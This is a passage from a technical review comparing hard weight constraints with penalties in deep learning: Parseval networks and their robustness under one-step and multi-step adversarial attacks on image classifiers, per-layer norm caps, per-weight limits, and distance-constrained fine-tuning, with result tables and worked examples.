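| | Full Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| | Orthogonality only | 81.07 | 70.33 | 63.78 | 49.97 | 32.99 |
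| | Full Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 98.38 | 97.04 | 95.18 | 92.71 | 88.11 |
| | Orthogonality only | 97.91 | 97.55 | 96.35 | 93.73 | 89.09 |
| | Full Parseval | 98.13 | 97.86 | 96.19 | 93.55 | 88.47 |

The full method beat the ordinary network under every attack in the table. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 at 1%, where accuracy rose from 44.62% to 55.41%.

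Only about half of that gain came from the weight matrices, since orthogonality without the averaging in residual blocks reached 49.97%. Under attacks of size 2.2%, networks with orthogonality alone were less accurate than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 (61.38% against 67.21%) and CIFAR-100 (32.99% against 34.49%). The full method's advantage at that size therefore depended on the averaging, which changes the architecture and does not constrain any weight matrix. On SVHN, however, orthogonality alone did best under the two largest attacks.

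The differences in accuracy on unaltered images were small. Cisse and colleagues write that Parseval networks did better on all the datasets, but their own results show accuracy on SVHN falling from 98.38% to 98.13%. The gain on CIFAR-10 was 65 images out of 10,000, and the loss on SVHN was 65 out of 26,032. They report one figure for each network and no spread over repeated runs, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

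They also trained networks on a mixture of ordinary images and one-step adversarial examples. Parseval training still helped against most of the smaller attacks, but at an attack size of 2.2% on CIFAR-100, the full method reached 39.56% accuracy, against 51.78% for the ordinary network. The Parseval network trained without adversarial examples did slightly better than the full method, at 41.19%. On CIFAR-10, at the same attack size, the two adversarially trained networks were nearly equal, at 84.53% and 84.87%.

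### What a one-step attack can miss

All these robustness figures come from the one-step fast gradient sign method. Its single gradient describes the loss only near the original image. If the loss is curved, a full step can miss closer images that the network misclassifies.

Suppose that after a shift of size $t$ in the direction of the attack, the margin of the correct class is $(t-0.5)^2-0.01$. The margin starts at 0.24 and falls at first, so a one-step attack of size 1 moves to $t=1$, where the margin is 0.24 again and the label is still correct. An attack that takes steps of 0.1 reaches $t=0.5$, where the margin is −0.01 and the label is wrong. A test that used only the one-step attack would count this image as robust, although a shift half as large makes the network misclassify it.

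A training method can raise accuracy under a one-step attack just by making the loss more curved, and the original experiments cannot rule this out for Parseval training. Cisse and colleagues describe the many-step version of the attack but did not use it. They chose the one-step version partly because its adversarial examples transfer between networks, which makes it a reasonable test against an attacker who does not know the network. Their theory covers a stronger threat, the worst possible change of a given size.

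Cisse and colleagues say they aimed for robustness to $\ell_2$ changes in the input, but they tested the networks with the fast gradient sign method, which is an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

### Later tests with stronger attacks

The closest later comparison is by Tsuzuku and colleagues, who trained the same type of 16-layer network on SVHN. They ran 100 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses repeated optimisation to search for a change that is small in the $\ell_2$ norm, the norm that Parseval training is meant to control. The Parseval network was slightly less accurate than one with weight decay at every size of change: 71.35% against 72.38% at 0.2, 17.92% against 20.98% at 0.5, and 0.94% against 2.02% at 1.0. Without an attack, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 98.30% and 98.31%.

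A change of size 0.5 is about 1.8% of the length of a uniformly mid-grey image. Cisse and colleagues reported 88% accuracy on SVHN for one-step changes of 2.2%. The two attacks are not directly comparable, but the difference in results shows how much vulnerability the one-step test may have missed.

*Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018) reimplemented Parseval training in an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. It kept weight decay, so it tested Parseval training as an addition to weight decay rather than a replacement for it. It also kept batch normalisation, updated all the rows, and fixed both averaging coefficients at 0.5. The best value of $\beta$ was 0.01, over thirty times the original value. At 0.01, one update moves a singular value of 1.5 to 1.481.

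*Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), a thesis that includes this work, also tests the networks against a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.6 of 255 levels, or roughly 33 dB). Median accuracy was 1.18% for the ordinary network and 1.72% for the Parseval network. Both failed almost completely, even though the changes were only about a third as large as the 8 levels that Mądry and colleagues used.

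The thesis also includes one-step transfer attacks, which test every network on the same altered images. Parseval training raised accuracy from 61.49% to 68.21% on images prepared with a third network, and from 72.51% to 73.87% on images prepared with a fourth. These images did not depend on the defended network's gradients, so misleading gradients cannot explain the gains. Parseval training may therefore have helped against weak attacks like these, even though it gave almost no protection against PGD.

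Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, found a larger benefit on CIFAR-10 but none on MNIST. They tested two networks on each dataset, using PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The table below gives accuracies from all three evaluations. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the networks and attacks differ between rows.

| Evaluation | Attack | Ordinary | Parseval |
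|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuzuku and colleagues, SVHN | Carlini–Wagner, size 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% |
| *Graphs for deep learning representations*, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 0.01 | 1.18% | 1.72% |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, first network | PGD, 0.01 | 21.34% | 27.91% |
| Yan and colleagues, CIFAR-10, second network | PGD, 0.01 | 34.41% | 36.59% |
| Yan and colleagues, MNIST, fully connected | PGD, 0.1 | 1.19% | 1.18% |
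| Yan and colleagues, MNIST, convolutional | PGD, 0.1 | 26.17% | 23.06% |

Results on the convolutional MNIST network show that a one-step attack can be a misleading test of robustness. Parseval training raised the network's accuracy from 53.88% to 66.48% under one of Yan and colleagues' one-step attacks, but lowered it by three percentage points under PGD.

However, their study may underestimate the method because they applied Parseval training only while fine-tuning already trained networks, with a $\beta$ of 0.0001 on MNIST and 0.0003 on CIFAR-10. Such small updates need thousands of steps to change the singular values much, so the fine-tuned matrices may have been little closer to orthogonal than the originals.

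Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) used a much stricter version in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*. They set $\beta$ to 0.5, which reduces a singular value from 1.1 to 0.98 in one update, and the resulting weights satisfied the orthogonality condition. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD and noted that even ten steps were much stronger than one. But they compared Parseval networks only with other Lipschitz-limited models, so their results don't show whether strict orthogonality beats weight decay. Layers that are exactly orthogonal by construction allow a more direct test.

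### Why the intended limit may not have held

Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, argue that the original method never strictly enforced its Lipschitz limit, because it ignored batch normalisation and used a very small $\beta$. Their evidence comes from the distances between training images. Suppose two images of different classes differ by at most 0.25 in any pixel, and a network gives each a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The scores then change by 1 when the input changes by at most 0.25, so the network's Lipschitz constant for $\ell_\infty$ changes must be at least 4.

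They calculated that, for networks with such outputs, a Lipschitz constant below about 4 would prevent a perfect fit to the training data. Since Parseval training allows the training loss to approach zero, they concluded that the real constant must be larger. The network as a whole was therefore not held to a constant of one, but this does not prove that the hidden layers exceeded their limits, because the last layer has only weight decay and could supply the extra sensitivity.

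Parseval training is mostly a penalty method, so its failures under strong attacks are evidence against the method as people have used it, but much weaker evidence against hard limits on a network's sensitivity. Its successes, likewise, are not evidence in favour of hard constraints.

### Accuracy on new data

The small gain in ordinary accuracy has held up better than the robustness claims, at least on CIFAR-10. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega confirmed over ten random seeds that Parseval training improved accuracy on unaltered test images. In 2019, Lassance and colleagues reported error rates of 11.9% for the ordinary network and 10.2% for the Parseval network. The improvement was larger than in the original experiments, but they trained without the random crops and flips that Cisse and colleagues used to vary the training images, and regularisation often helps more when the training data are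 less varied.

The benefit did not extend to tolerance of corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images with blur, noise, fog and similar corruptions, the average error was 31.6% for the ordinary network and 30.5% for the Parseval network. The Parseval network's error was lower only because it made fewer errors on clean images. Corruption added 20.3 percentage points to its error, compared with 19.7 for the ordinary network.

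The gain in ordinary accuracy may come more from better-conditioned weights than from low sensitivity. Cisse and colleagues found that Parseval networks trained faster, and suggested that this was because having similar singular values makes optimisation easier. Their fully connected networks also used far more of the available dimensions. In the second layer, capturing 99% of the variation in the activations took 82.6% of the dimensions with Parseval training but only 1.5% with weight decay. Unlike the overall scale of the weights, the ratios between singular values can still matter when batch normalisation follows the layer. An upper limit on the spectral norm would not make the singular values similar, because it does not raise the small ones.

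The gain has not appeared in every experiment. In Yan and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, Parseval training raised ordinary accuracy from 79.74% to 80.48% in one CIFAR-10 network but lowered it from 89.64% to 88.20% in the other. Lassance and colleagues could not find settings that gave Parseval training good accuracy on a version of ImageNet with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

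## Capping the norm of every layer during training

A cap on each layer's norm comes closer to a hard constraint than Parseval training does. After every training step, the algorithm computes the norm of each weight matrix and shrinks any matrix whose norm exceeds a set limit. Gouk and colleagues found that image classifiers trained this way were usually more accurate than unregularised ones or ones trained with a penalty on the spectral norm. But the hard limit may not explain the advantage over the penalty, because their cap also controlled batch normalisation and the penalty did not. They also didn't compare the cap with ordinary weight decay, the most obvious alternative.

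### Max-norm and the spectral norm penalty

In their 2014 paper on dropout, Srivastava and colleagues used an early cap, which they called max-norm, to limit the length of each unit's weight vector. According to Gouk and colleagues, it slightly improved networks trained with dropout. Each weight vector is one row of the layer's matrix, so the spectral norm of the whole matrix can still exceed the limit.

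Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, put a penalty on the spectral norm of each whole matrix. Training then minimises

$$E(W) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma(W_k)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma(W_k)$ is the spectral norm of layer $k$. The gradient of this penalty acts only on the direction that the matrix stretches most. Take a matrix with singular values of 6.71 and 2.24, and let the learning rate times $\lambda$ be 0.01. One step on the spectral penalty gives 6.64 and 2.24, while weight decay of the same strength gives 6.64 and 2.22. Yoshida and Miyato argued that weight decay may lose useful information because it shrinks the matrix in every direction.

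They compared the two penalties on four combinations of network and dataset. These are the test accuracies, in per cent, for training with 64 and with 4,096 images per step:

| Network and dataset | Weight decay, 64 | Spectral penalty, 64 | Weight decay, 4,096 | Spectral penalty, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Network in network, CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
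| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.8 | 70.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

With small batches, the spectral penalty and weight decay each did better in two comparisons. With large batches, the spectral penalty did better in all four, but Yoshida and Miyato used the same weight-decay coefficient, 0.0001, for both batch sizes. Batches of 4,096 gave 64 times fewer steps per pass through the data, and they raised the learning rate only tenfold, so weight decay shrank the weights less than a sixth as much in each pass. The spectral penalty weakened by the same factor, but its coefficient may have suited large batches better.

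### Rescaling after every step

Gouk and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit $c$ on each layer. The optimiser takes an ordinary step, and the algorithm then computes the norm of every weight matrix and applies

$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\max\left(1,\; \|W\|/c\right)} .$$

If a layer's norm exceeds the limit $c$, the algorithm divides every weight in that layer by the norm over $c$. For example, if the norm is 5 and the limit is 4, it divides them by 1.25. If the norm is at most $c$, the weights stay the same. The method's developers first considered penalising the product of all the layers' norms, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, but found deep networks hard to train that way. With a separate cap on each of $K$ layers, the product is at most $c^K$.

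The rescaling shrinks all the singular values, including those already below the limit. The rescaled matrix is as close to the original as any allowed matrix in spectral norm, but the standard convergence proof requires the closest one in Euclidean distance. Gouk and colleagues call their projection improper for this reason, though they saw no harm from it in practice.

Capping a layer's norm resembles weight decay because both methods shrink all of the layer's weights in proportion. Suppose the limit is 4 and a training step raises the norm to 4.02. The cap then multiplies the whole matrix by about 0.995, as a weight-decay step with a strength of 0.005 would. Weight decay applies the same factor at every step, whereas the cap acts only when the norm exceeds 4, and shrinks the matrix just enough to bring the norm back to the limit.

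The method works with the spectral norm, the row-sum norm or the column-sum norm, which is the largest total of absolute values in any column. The row-sum and column-sum norms are quick to compute exactly, even for convolutions. For a convolution, the algorithm sums the absolute weights in each filter and puts the results in a table with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. If the table's rows are (1.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9), the row-sum norm is 1.7 and the column-sum norm is 1.5.

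The spectral norm is harder to compute because the full matrix for a convolution can be very large. A convolution with three-by-three filters and 64 channels in and out has only 36,864 weights, but on a 32-by-32 image its full matrix has about 4.3 billion entries. Gouk and colleagues avoid building this matrix by running power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose. Given enough rounds, this finds the layer's true spectral norm, whereas Yoshida and Miyato's penalty uses the norm of a flattened matrix, which is not the same.

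Power iteration stopped early underestimates the norm, because it measures how much the matrix stretches one vector, which may not yet point in the direction of greatest stretch. In their 2018 preprint, Gouk and colleagues ran one iteration per training step. When they later computed the norms to convergence in a network with a cap of 4, some layers slightly exceeded the cap. The row-sum and column-sum caps avoid this problem and take less time to apply. A pass through CIFAR-10 took 40 seconds without regularisation, 42 with either of these caps, 48 with the spectral penalty and 52 with the spectral cap.

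Batch normalisation needs its own cap because it can otherwise undo the limit on the weights before it. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a channel's learned scale to its standard deviation. If this constant is 10, a cap of 4 multiplies the learned scales by 0.4.

The best cap may be higher with dropout than without it. At test time, the network multiplies its activations by the fraction of units kept during training, which in a ReLU network is equivalent to shrinking the weights. With a dropout rate of one half, a layer trained to a norm of 4 has a norm of 2 at test time.

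### Accuracy on new data

To show how a cap changes the fitted function, Gouk and colleagues' preprint includes a small experiment with networks trained on 1,000 points from $\sin x + \tfrac15\cos 19x$, a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. At intermediate caps, the networks fitted the wave but not the ripple. At a cap of 1 they fitted neither, even though the sine wave has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Gouk and colleagues suspected that the optimiser could not find the solution.

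On CIFAR-100, the spectral cap raised the accuracy of VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, from 64.17% to 70.19% with batch normalisation. Without it, accuracy rose only from 56.14% to 57.51%. VGG19 with the spectral penalty reached 56.21%, also without batch normalisation, so that figure is not comparable with 70.19%. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.33% with neither method, 95.58% with the penalty and 95.64% with the cap, which classified six more images out of 10,000 correctly than the penalty did.

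The preprint gives a single figure for each image classifier. For the 2021 journal version, Gouk and colleagues reran the image experiments with five random seeds and used batch normalisation in every network. They also added SINS-10, a set of 100,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, which they had divided into ten separate parts, each with its own training and test images. The mean accuracies, in per cent, were:

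| Dataset | Network | None | Spectral penalty | Spectral cap | Column-sum cap | Row-sum cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 90.43 | 90.14 | 92.57 | 92.48 | 91.64 |
| | Wide residual | 95.13 | 95.21 | 95.32 | 95.34 | 95.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG19 | 65.46 | 65.32 | 68.25 | 69.59 | 69.16 |
| | Wide residual | 77.94 | 77.93 | 79.00 | 78.16 | 79.39 |
| SVHN | VGG-style | 96.90 | 96.88 | 96.94 | 97.17 | 97.35 |
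| | Wide residual | 97.97 | 98.02 | 97.93 | 98.00 | 98.03 |
| SINS-10 | VGG-style | 63.73 | 63.81 | 69.96 | 71.24 | 70.92 |
| | Wide residual | 68.26 | 76.85 | 75.89 | 72.85 | 74.09 |

With VGG19 on CIFAR-100, the spectral cap beat the penalty by 2.93 percentage points. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.38 and 0.24, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the advantage depends heavily on the network and the data. The wide residual network gained nothing on SVHN, and on SINS-10 the penalty did better than any of the caps. It led the spectral cap there by about one point, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 2.0 across the ten parts, and Gouk and colleagues did not test that difference directly.

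In the preprint, the wide residual network with the spectral penalty failed to train on SVHN and scored 9.09%. In the rerun for the journal version, it scored 98.02%, so the earlier failure did not reflect a basic limit of the method.

Caps helped most when training data were scarce. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, capped VGG networks were about ten percentage points more accurate than the weaker alternatives, and the difference narrowed as the training set grew. The spectral penalty gave wide residual networks a similar advantage on small training sets, so this benefit does not require a hard limit.

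Gouk and colleagues also trained small fully connected networks on ten tabular datasets. The row-sum cap with batch normalisation had a higher mean accuracy than batch normalisation alone on all ten. The largest gain, from 86.21% to 90.86%, was on a dataset of spoken vowels. The overall difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, but the test compared eight methods at once and so required a large gap in average rank. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win all ten comparisons about once in 500 times, though choosing the best of three caps makes such a result somewhat more likely. The spectral cap did worse than batch normalisation alone on six of the ten datasets. None of these experiments included a penalty.

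### Whether the hard limit explains the gains

The cap and the penalty controlled different quantities. For convolutions, the cap used an estimate of the layer's true spectral norm, while the penalty used the norm of the flattened filters. The treatment of batch normalisation is probably a bigger difference. Gouk and colleagues tuned separate limits for convolutional, fully connected and batch normalisation layers, but the penalty covered only the weight matrices. In networks with batch normalisation, penalising the scale of the weights before a normalisation layer mostly changes the effective learning rate, while capping the normalisation layer limits the function itself.

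The preprint's results fit this explanation. The cap improved results on CIFAR-100 by six points with batch normalisation and by little more than one without it. Gouk and colleagues also found that the Lipschitz constants of individual layers varied widely in the network with batch normalisation, and were often more than ten times those under other methods. A penalty on the normalisation ratios might have closed much of the gap, but they did not test one in either version of the paper.

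Neither version compares the caps with ordinary weight decay, which could have been a strong competitor. In Yoshida and Miyato's small-batch experiments on CIFAR-100, weight decay raised accuracy from 62.6% to 67.2% in one network and from 67.5% to 71.8% in another. Those gains are larger than the 2.8 to 4.1 points that the caps added to VGG19 in the journal version. Weight decay might have helped VGG19 less, since the networks differ, but a gain over no regularisation does not show that a cap is better than the usual penalty.

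The journal version also shows that the spectral cap reduced the layers' norms more than the spectral penalty did. This would be expected even if both methods could reach the same norms, because Gouk and colleagues chose the penalty's coefficient for accuracy, and a larger coefficient would have pushed the norms lower.

The caps were also hard to tune. Gouk and colleagues multiplied the best limits for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 by a common factor. Accuracy fell sharply when the limits were slightly too low, and declined slowly towards the unregularised result when they were too high. Overly tight limits pose a similar danger in the lasso. The best limits also varied so much between datasets, networks and norms that Gouk and colleagues could not recommend a typical range.

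### Why the caps give no useful certificate

A network can satisfy every cap and still have an enormous Lipschitz bound. The preprint's VGG19 network for CIFAR-10 had a spectral cap of 4, and over 19 layers this allows a bound of

$$4^{19} \approx 2.7\times 10^{11} .$$

The images had pixel values from −1 to 1, so moving one colour value by a single level out of 255 changes it by about 0.008. Certifying a prediction against even that change would require a margin of about three billion. The few layers that exceeded the cap would raise the bound further.

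A tighter cap would lower the bound but also reduce accuracy. At a cap of 2, the network already underfitted its training data, and the bound was still $2^{19}$, or 524,288. The caps that gave the best accuracy were therefore far too loose for certification. The true Lipschitz constant may be much smaller than these bounds, but Gouk and colleagues did not test empirical robustness by attacking their networks.

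*MaxGain*, a follow-up by the same group, limits sensitivity only on real data. For each batch of training images, it measures how much a layer stretches each of its inputs and rescales the weights if the largest stretch factor exceeds the limit. In a VGG19 network with a limit of 2, the factors on test images were almost the same as on training images and never far above 2. An attacker can still look for input directions that do not occur with ordinary images, which the layer may stretch much more.

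The effect on accuracy was small. Adding the method to batch normalisation raised accuracy from 90.80% to 91.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.34% to 75.89% on CIFAR-100. On SINS-10, the change from 70.13% to 70.65% was not significant (p = 0.332), and the method gave no gain when the networks also used dropout.

### Limits on individual weights

Leimkuhler, Vlaar and colleagues (2021), in *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics*, did compare hard constraints with weight decay. Their main method keeps each weight $\theta$ between $-r$ and $r$ by giving it a partner $\xi$ such that

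$$\theta^2+\xi^2=r^2 .$$

Training moves the pair around a circle of radius $r$, so the weight cannot leave its range. The method can also add random noise to each step, which helps the optimiser explore. Limits on individual weights control a layer's norm only loosely. With 784 inputs and a limit of 0.05 per weight, the row-sum norm can reach 39.2.

On a toy problem with two interlocking spirals, the constraint combined with noise reached 91.7% test accuracy, against 81% for ordinary training. Weight decay did not improve accuracy. The constraint and the noise each made the class boundaries smoother. The boundaries' average curvature was 9.38 with the constraint alone and 8.73 with noise alone, against 51.1 with weight decay.

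The advantage almost disappeared on real images. Leimkuhler and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on 10,000 small images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Over five runs, mean accuracy was 87.63% with the constraint and 87.47% with the best weight decay. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the weight-decay runs (0.38 points). The constraint did lower the test loss, from 0.531 to 0.386. Since the accuracies were nearly equal, the constrained network was probably less confident when it was wrong.

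They also compared a penalty and a constraint on the same quantity, the distance of each weight matrix from orthogonality. They argue that a strong penalty requires small training steps. For example, with a penalty $\tfrac{k}{2}(w-1)^2$, each gradient step multiplies the weight's distance from 1 by $1-\eta k$. At a learning rate of 0.1, any $k$ above 20 makes the weight overshoot 1 by more at each step. On a harder spiral problem, the constraint worked better than the penalty in networks with more than three hidden layers, even after a search over penalty strengths and learning rates. This is good evidence that a constraint can be easier to optimise, but the task had only 500 training points in two dimensions.

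Weight decay won on language. Leimkuhler and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on two text collections. These were the lowest validation losses:

| Text collection | No regularisation | Limit on each weight | Tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 4.83 | 4.81 | 4.77 |
| WikiText-2 | 5.13 | 5.09 | 5.01 |

The paper's main text reports only the comparison without weight decay, in which the constraint performs better. Leimkuhler and colleagues put the weight-decay results in the appendix, where they acknowledge that carefully tuned weight decay outperforms the constraint.

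## Fine-tuning within a fixed distance of the pre-trained weights

A constraint can also limit how far the weights move during training, rather than how large they are. This suits fine-tuning, which takes a network already trained on a large dataset and trains it further on a small one. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, compared penalties with constraints on the distance from the pre-trained weights, using two measures of distance. The constraint gave higher accuracy in 25 of 28 comparisons, a much clearer result than caps on the norm had produced. But part of the gap probably comes from how the penalties worked, and in later experiments by other researchers, a selectively applied penalty did slightly better than hard limits.

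### A generalisation bound based on distance

Let $W_j^0$ be the pre-trained matrix of layer $j$ and $W_j$ the fine-tuned one. Suppose that both have a row-sum norm of at most $B_j$, and that the row-sum norm of their difference is at most $D_j$. For plain chains of layers, without residual connections, Gouk and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected loss on new data is at most

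$$\text{training loss} \;+\; \frac{4\sqrt{\log(2d)}\;c\,\rho\, C\,\Bigl(\sum_j \frac{D_j}{B_j}\Bigr)\prod_j 2B_j}{\sqrt{m}} \;+\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of input values, $C$ the largest absolute value an input can take, and $c$ the number of classes. The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ is its Lipschitz constant.

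The middle term adds up how far each layer moves during fine-tuning, relative to its size, and multiplies the total by the product of the layers' norms, which pre-training largely determines. If the weights do not move, the middle term is zero, because a network cannot overfit data it was never trained on. Only the last term remains, which is 0.04 for 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$.

The bound is far too loose to predict test error. The loss cannot exceed 1, but the middle term is about 14,500 for ten layers with $B_j = 1$ and $D_j = 0.1$, 100 classes, $\rho = 1$, and 10,000 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with pixel values between −1 and 1. Getting the term below 1 would take about two trillion images.

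Gouk and colleagues also derive a bound for the Frobenius norm. This bound multiplies movement in one layer by $\sqrt{n}$ for every later layer, where $n$ is the number of input values that later layer receives. For a convolution with 64 input channels on a 32-by-32 image, $\sqrt{n}$ is 256. They conclude that the row-sum norm is the better measure of distance for convolutional networks. Their row-sum bound has no $\sqrt{n}$ factors, but this alone does not show that the norm is better, because a matrix's row-sum norm can be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times its Frobenius norm. However, each row of a convolution's full matrix has few non-zero entries, so its row-sum norm does not grow with the size of the image.

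They checked the bounds on a small MNIST network with one convolutional layer, measuring distance from the random starting weights. The row-sum bound was orders of magnitude tighter than the Frobenius bound and an earlier one based on the spectral norm, but they say all three were too loose for choosing between models or guaranteeing performance on test data. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives newer bounds for fine-tuning that depend on the frozen network's features, but it analyses a penalty rather than a constraint.

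The theory therefore gives a reason to keep the distance small, but little reason to prefer a penalty over a projection or vice versa. The formula gives the same value for two networks with the same training loss, norms and distances, regardless of which method was used.

### Two distances and their projections

Suppose a training step has left one layer's weights at the following distance from their pre-trained values:

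$$\widehat W - W^0=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Frobenius distance is $\sqrt{11}\approx 3.32$. If the limit $\gamma$ is 2, the projection multiplies every entry of this difference by 2 / 3.32, or 0.60, and adds the result back to the pre-trained weights:

$$W \leftarrow W^0+\frac{\widehat W-W^0}{\max\bigl(1,\;\|\widehat W-W^0\|_F/\gamma\bigr)} .$$

This gives the nearest allowed matrix in the Euclidean sense.

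For the row-sum distance, the projection treats each row separately. The row totals are 4 and 1, so a limit of 2 halves the first row to (1.5, −0.5) and leaves the second unchanged. The nearest allowed row in Euclidean distance is (2, 0), but the standard way of finding it is slow on graphics processors, so Gouk and colleagues chose the simple rescaling instead. As with the caps on the norm, the standard convergence proof no longer applies, but Adam, the optimiser they used, has no general convergence guarantee anyway.

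The Frobenius penalty uses each layer's squared distance, a method Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 as L2-SP. The row-sum penalty uses the unsquared distance.

### Results on seven datasets

Gouk and colleagues fine-tuned two image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet: ResNet-101, a large residual network, and EfficientNetB0, a small one designed for mobile devices. The seven target datasets contained aircraft, butterflies, flowers, pets, faces of public figures (PubFig), textures (DTD) and everyday objects (Caltech). They tuned the settings with 20 trials of an automated search, then trained each network on the training and validation images together with five random seeds. These are the mean test accuracies, in per cent:

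| Network | Dataset | No regularisation | Frobenius penalty | Frobenius constraint | Row-sum penalty | Row-sum constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Aircraft | 51.81 | 60.16 | 69.61 | 58.52 | 72.04 |
| | Butterfly | 70.02 | 76.56 | 77.97 | 69.54 | 79.50 |
| | Flowers | 76.68 | 83.11 | 86.91 | 75.90 | 87.42 |
| | Pets | 84.19 | 86.23 | 90.47 | 84.22 | 89.23 |
| | PubFig | 75.36 | 83.79 | 84.14 | 79.17 | 88.75 |
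| | DTD | 66.15 | 69.87 | 70.97 | 69.53 | 70.23 |
| | Caltech | 75.32 | 79.94 | 78.45 | 79.19 | 79.11 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Aircraft | 54.58 | 69.26 | 70.87 | 66.96 | 75.22 |
| | Butterfly | 69.43 | 78.88 | 81.81 | 72.01 | 82.32 |
| | Flowers | 77.43 | 86.61 | 86.95 | 77.79 | 90.36 |
| | Pets | 84.87 | 89.79 | 89.33 | 89.24 | 91.38 |
| | PubFig | 75.51 | 84.04 | 88.45 | 85.33 | 90.30 |
| | DTD | 64.98 | 71.12 | 71.63 | 69.41 | 73.57 |
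| | Caltech | 81.07 | 82.91 | 84.30 | 82.10 | 84.84 |

With the Frobenius distance, the constraint beat the penalty on six of the seven datasets for each network. The average gain was 2.7 percentage points for ResNet-101 and 1.5 for EfficientNetB0. Much of the ResNet-101 average comes from Aircraft, where the gain was 9.5 points, compared with 1.6 for EfficientNetB0. On Caltech, the penalty beat the constraint by 1.5 points for ResNet-101, far more than the variation between seeds (standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.13).

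The gains were much larger with the row-sum distance, averaging 7.2 and 6.5 points. The row-sum constraint was the best method on every dataset for EfficientNetB0.

The comparison also included label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly less confident labels, and DELTA, which penalises changes in the network's features. Here are the average ranks among all seven methods, with 1 the best possible:

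| Method | ResNet-101 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|
| Row-sum constraint | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Frobenius constraint | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Label smoothing | 3.14 | 5.43 |
| Frobenius penalty | 4.00 | 3.71 |
| DELTA | 4.14 | 3.57 |
| Row-sum penalty | 5.57 | 5.00 |
| No regularisation | 6.71 | 7.00 |

### Does stopping early explain the gap?

Gouk and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. A penalty matches a limit at points where the penalised loss has zero slope. In practice, people stop training when accuracy levels off, usually before the loss reaches such a point, so the penalty may not keep the weights within the limit its coefficient is supposed to imply.

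This is a sound reason for the match to fail, but it does not show which method should do better. In the earlier example, the loss is $(w-3)^2$ and the penalty $2w^2$ matches a limit of 1. Starting from a pre-trained weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent gives 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 after the first three steps. Stopping there leaves the weight well inside the limit. Weights can instead end up outside the limit if they move far at first and the penalty pulls them back slowly. Once the network fits its training data, plain gradient descent shrinks the distance from the pre-trained weights by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step. If that fraction is 0.0001, 61% of the distance remains after 5,000 steps.

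A squared penalty also imposes a limit of its own, even if training stops early. Write $D$ for the total distance moved and $E_0$ for the loss at the start, where the penalty is zero. As long as training has lowered the penalised loss and the ordinary loss is not negative,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}D^2 \le E_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \sqrt{2E_0/\lambda} .$$

With a starting loss of 4.6, typical of guessing among 100 classes, and $\lambda = 0.01$, the distance cannot exceed about 30. This bound may be much looser than the matching limit. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance at each step of a penalised method, under assumptions about how smoothly the network's outputs depend on its weights.

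Tuning the penalty coefficient should also compensate for early stopping. If training ends with the weights too far from their pre-trained values, the search can select a larger coefficient. Early stopping would then change which coefficient is best, without necessarily lowering the accuracy at that coefficient.

The measured distances are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it. On Pets, Gouk and colleagues plotted the row-sum distance of every layer after training. Both the penalty and the constraint gave smaller distances than ordinary fine-tuning. Under the constraint, many layers ended exactly on the limit, while the penalty produced no such cluster. But one penalty coefficient shared by many layers would not put them all at the same distance even if training ran to completion, because moving some layers reduces the loss more than moving others. An example in *mars finetuning*,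 the code published by Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil, sets a limit of 6.6 for every pre-trained layer and 7.6 for the new final layer. If the penalty also had only two coefficients, the two methods divided the permitted movement among the layers differently.

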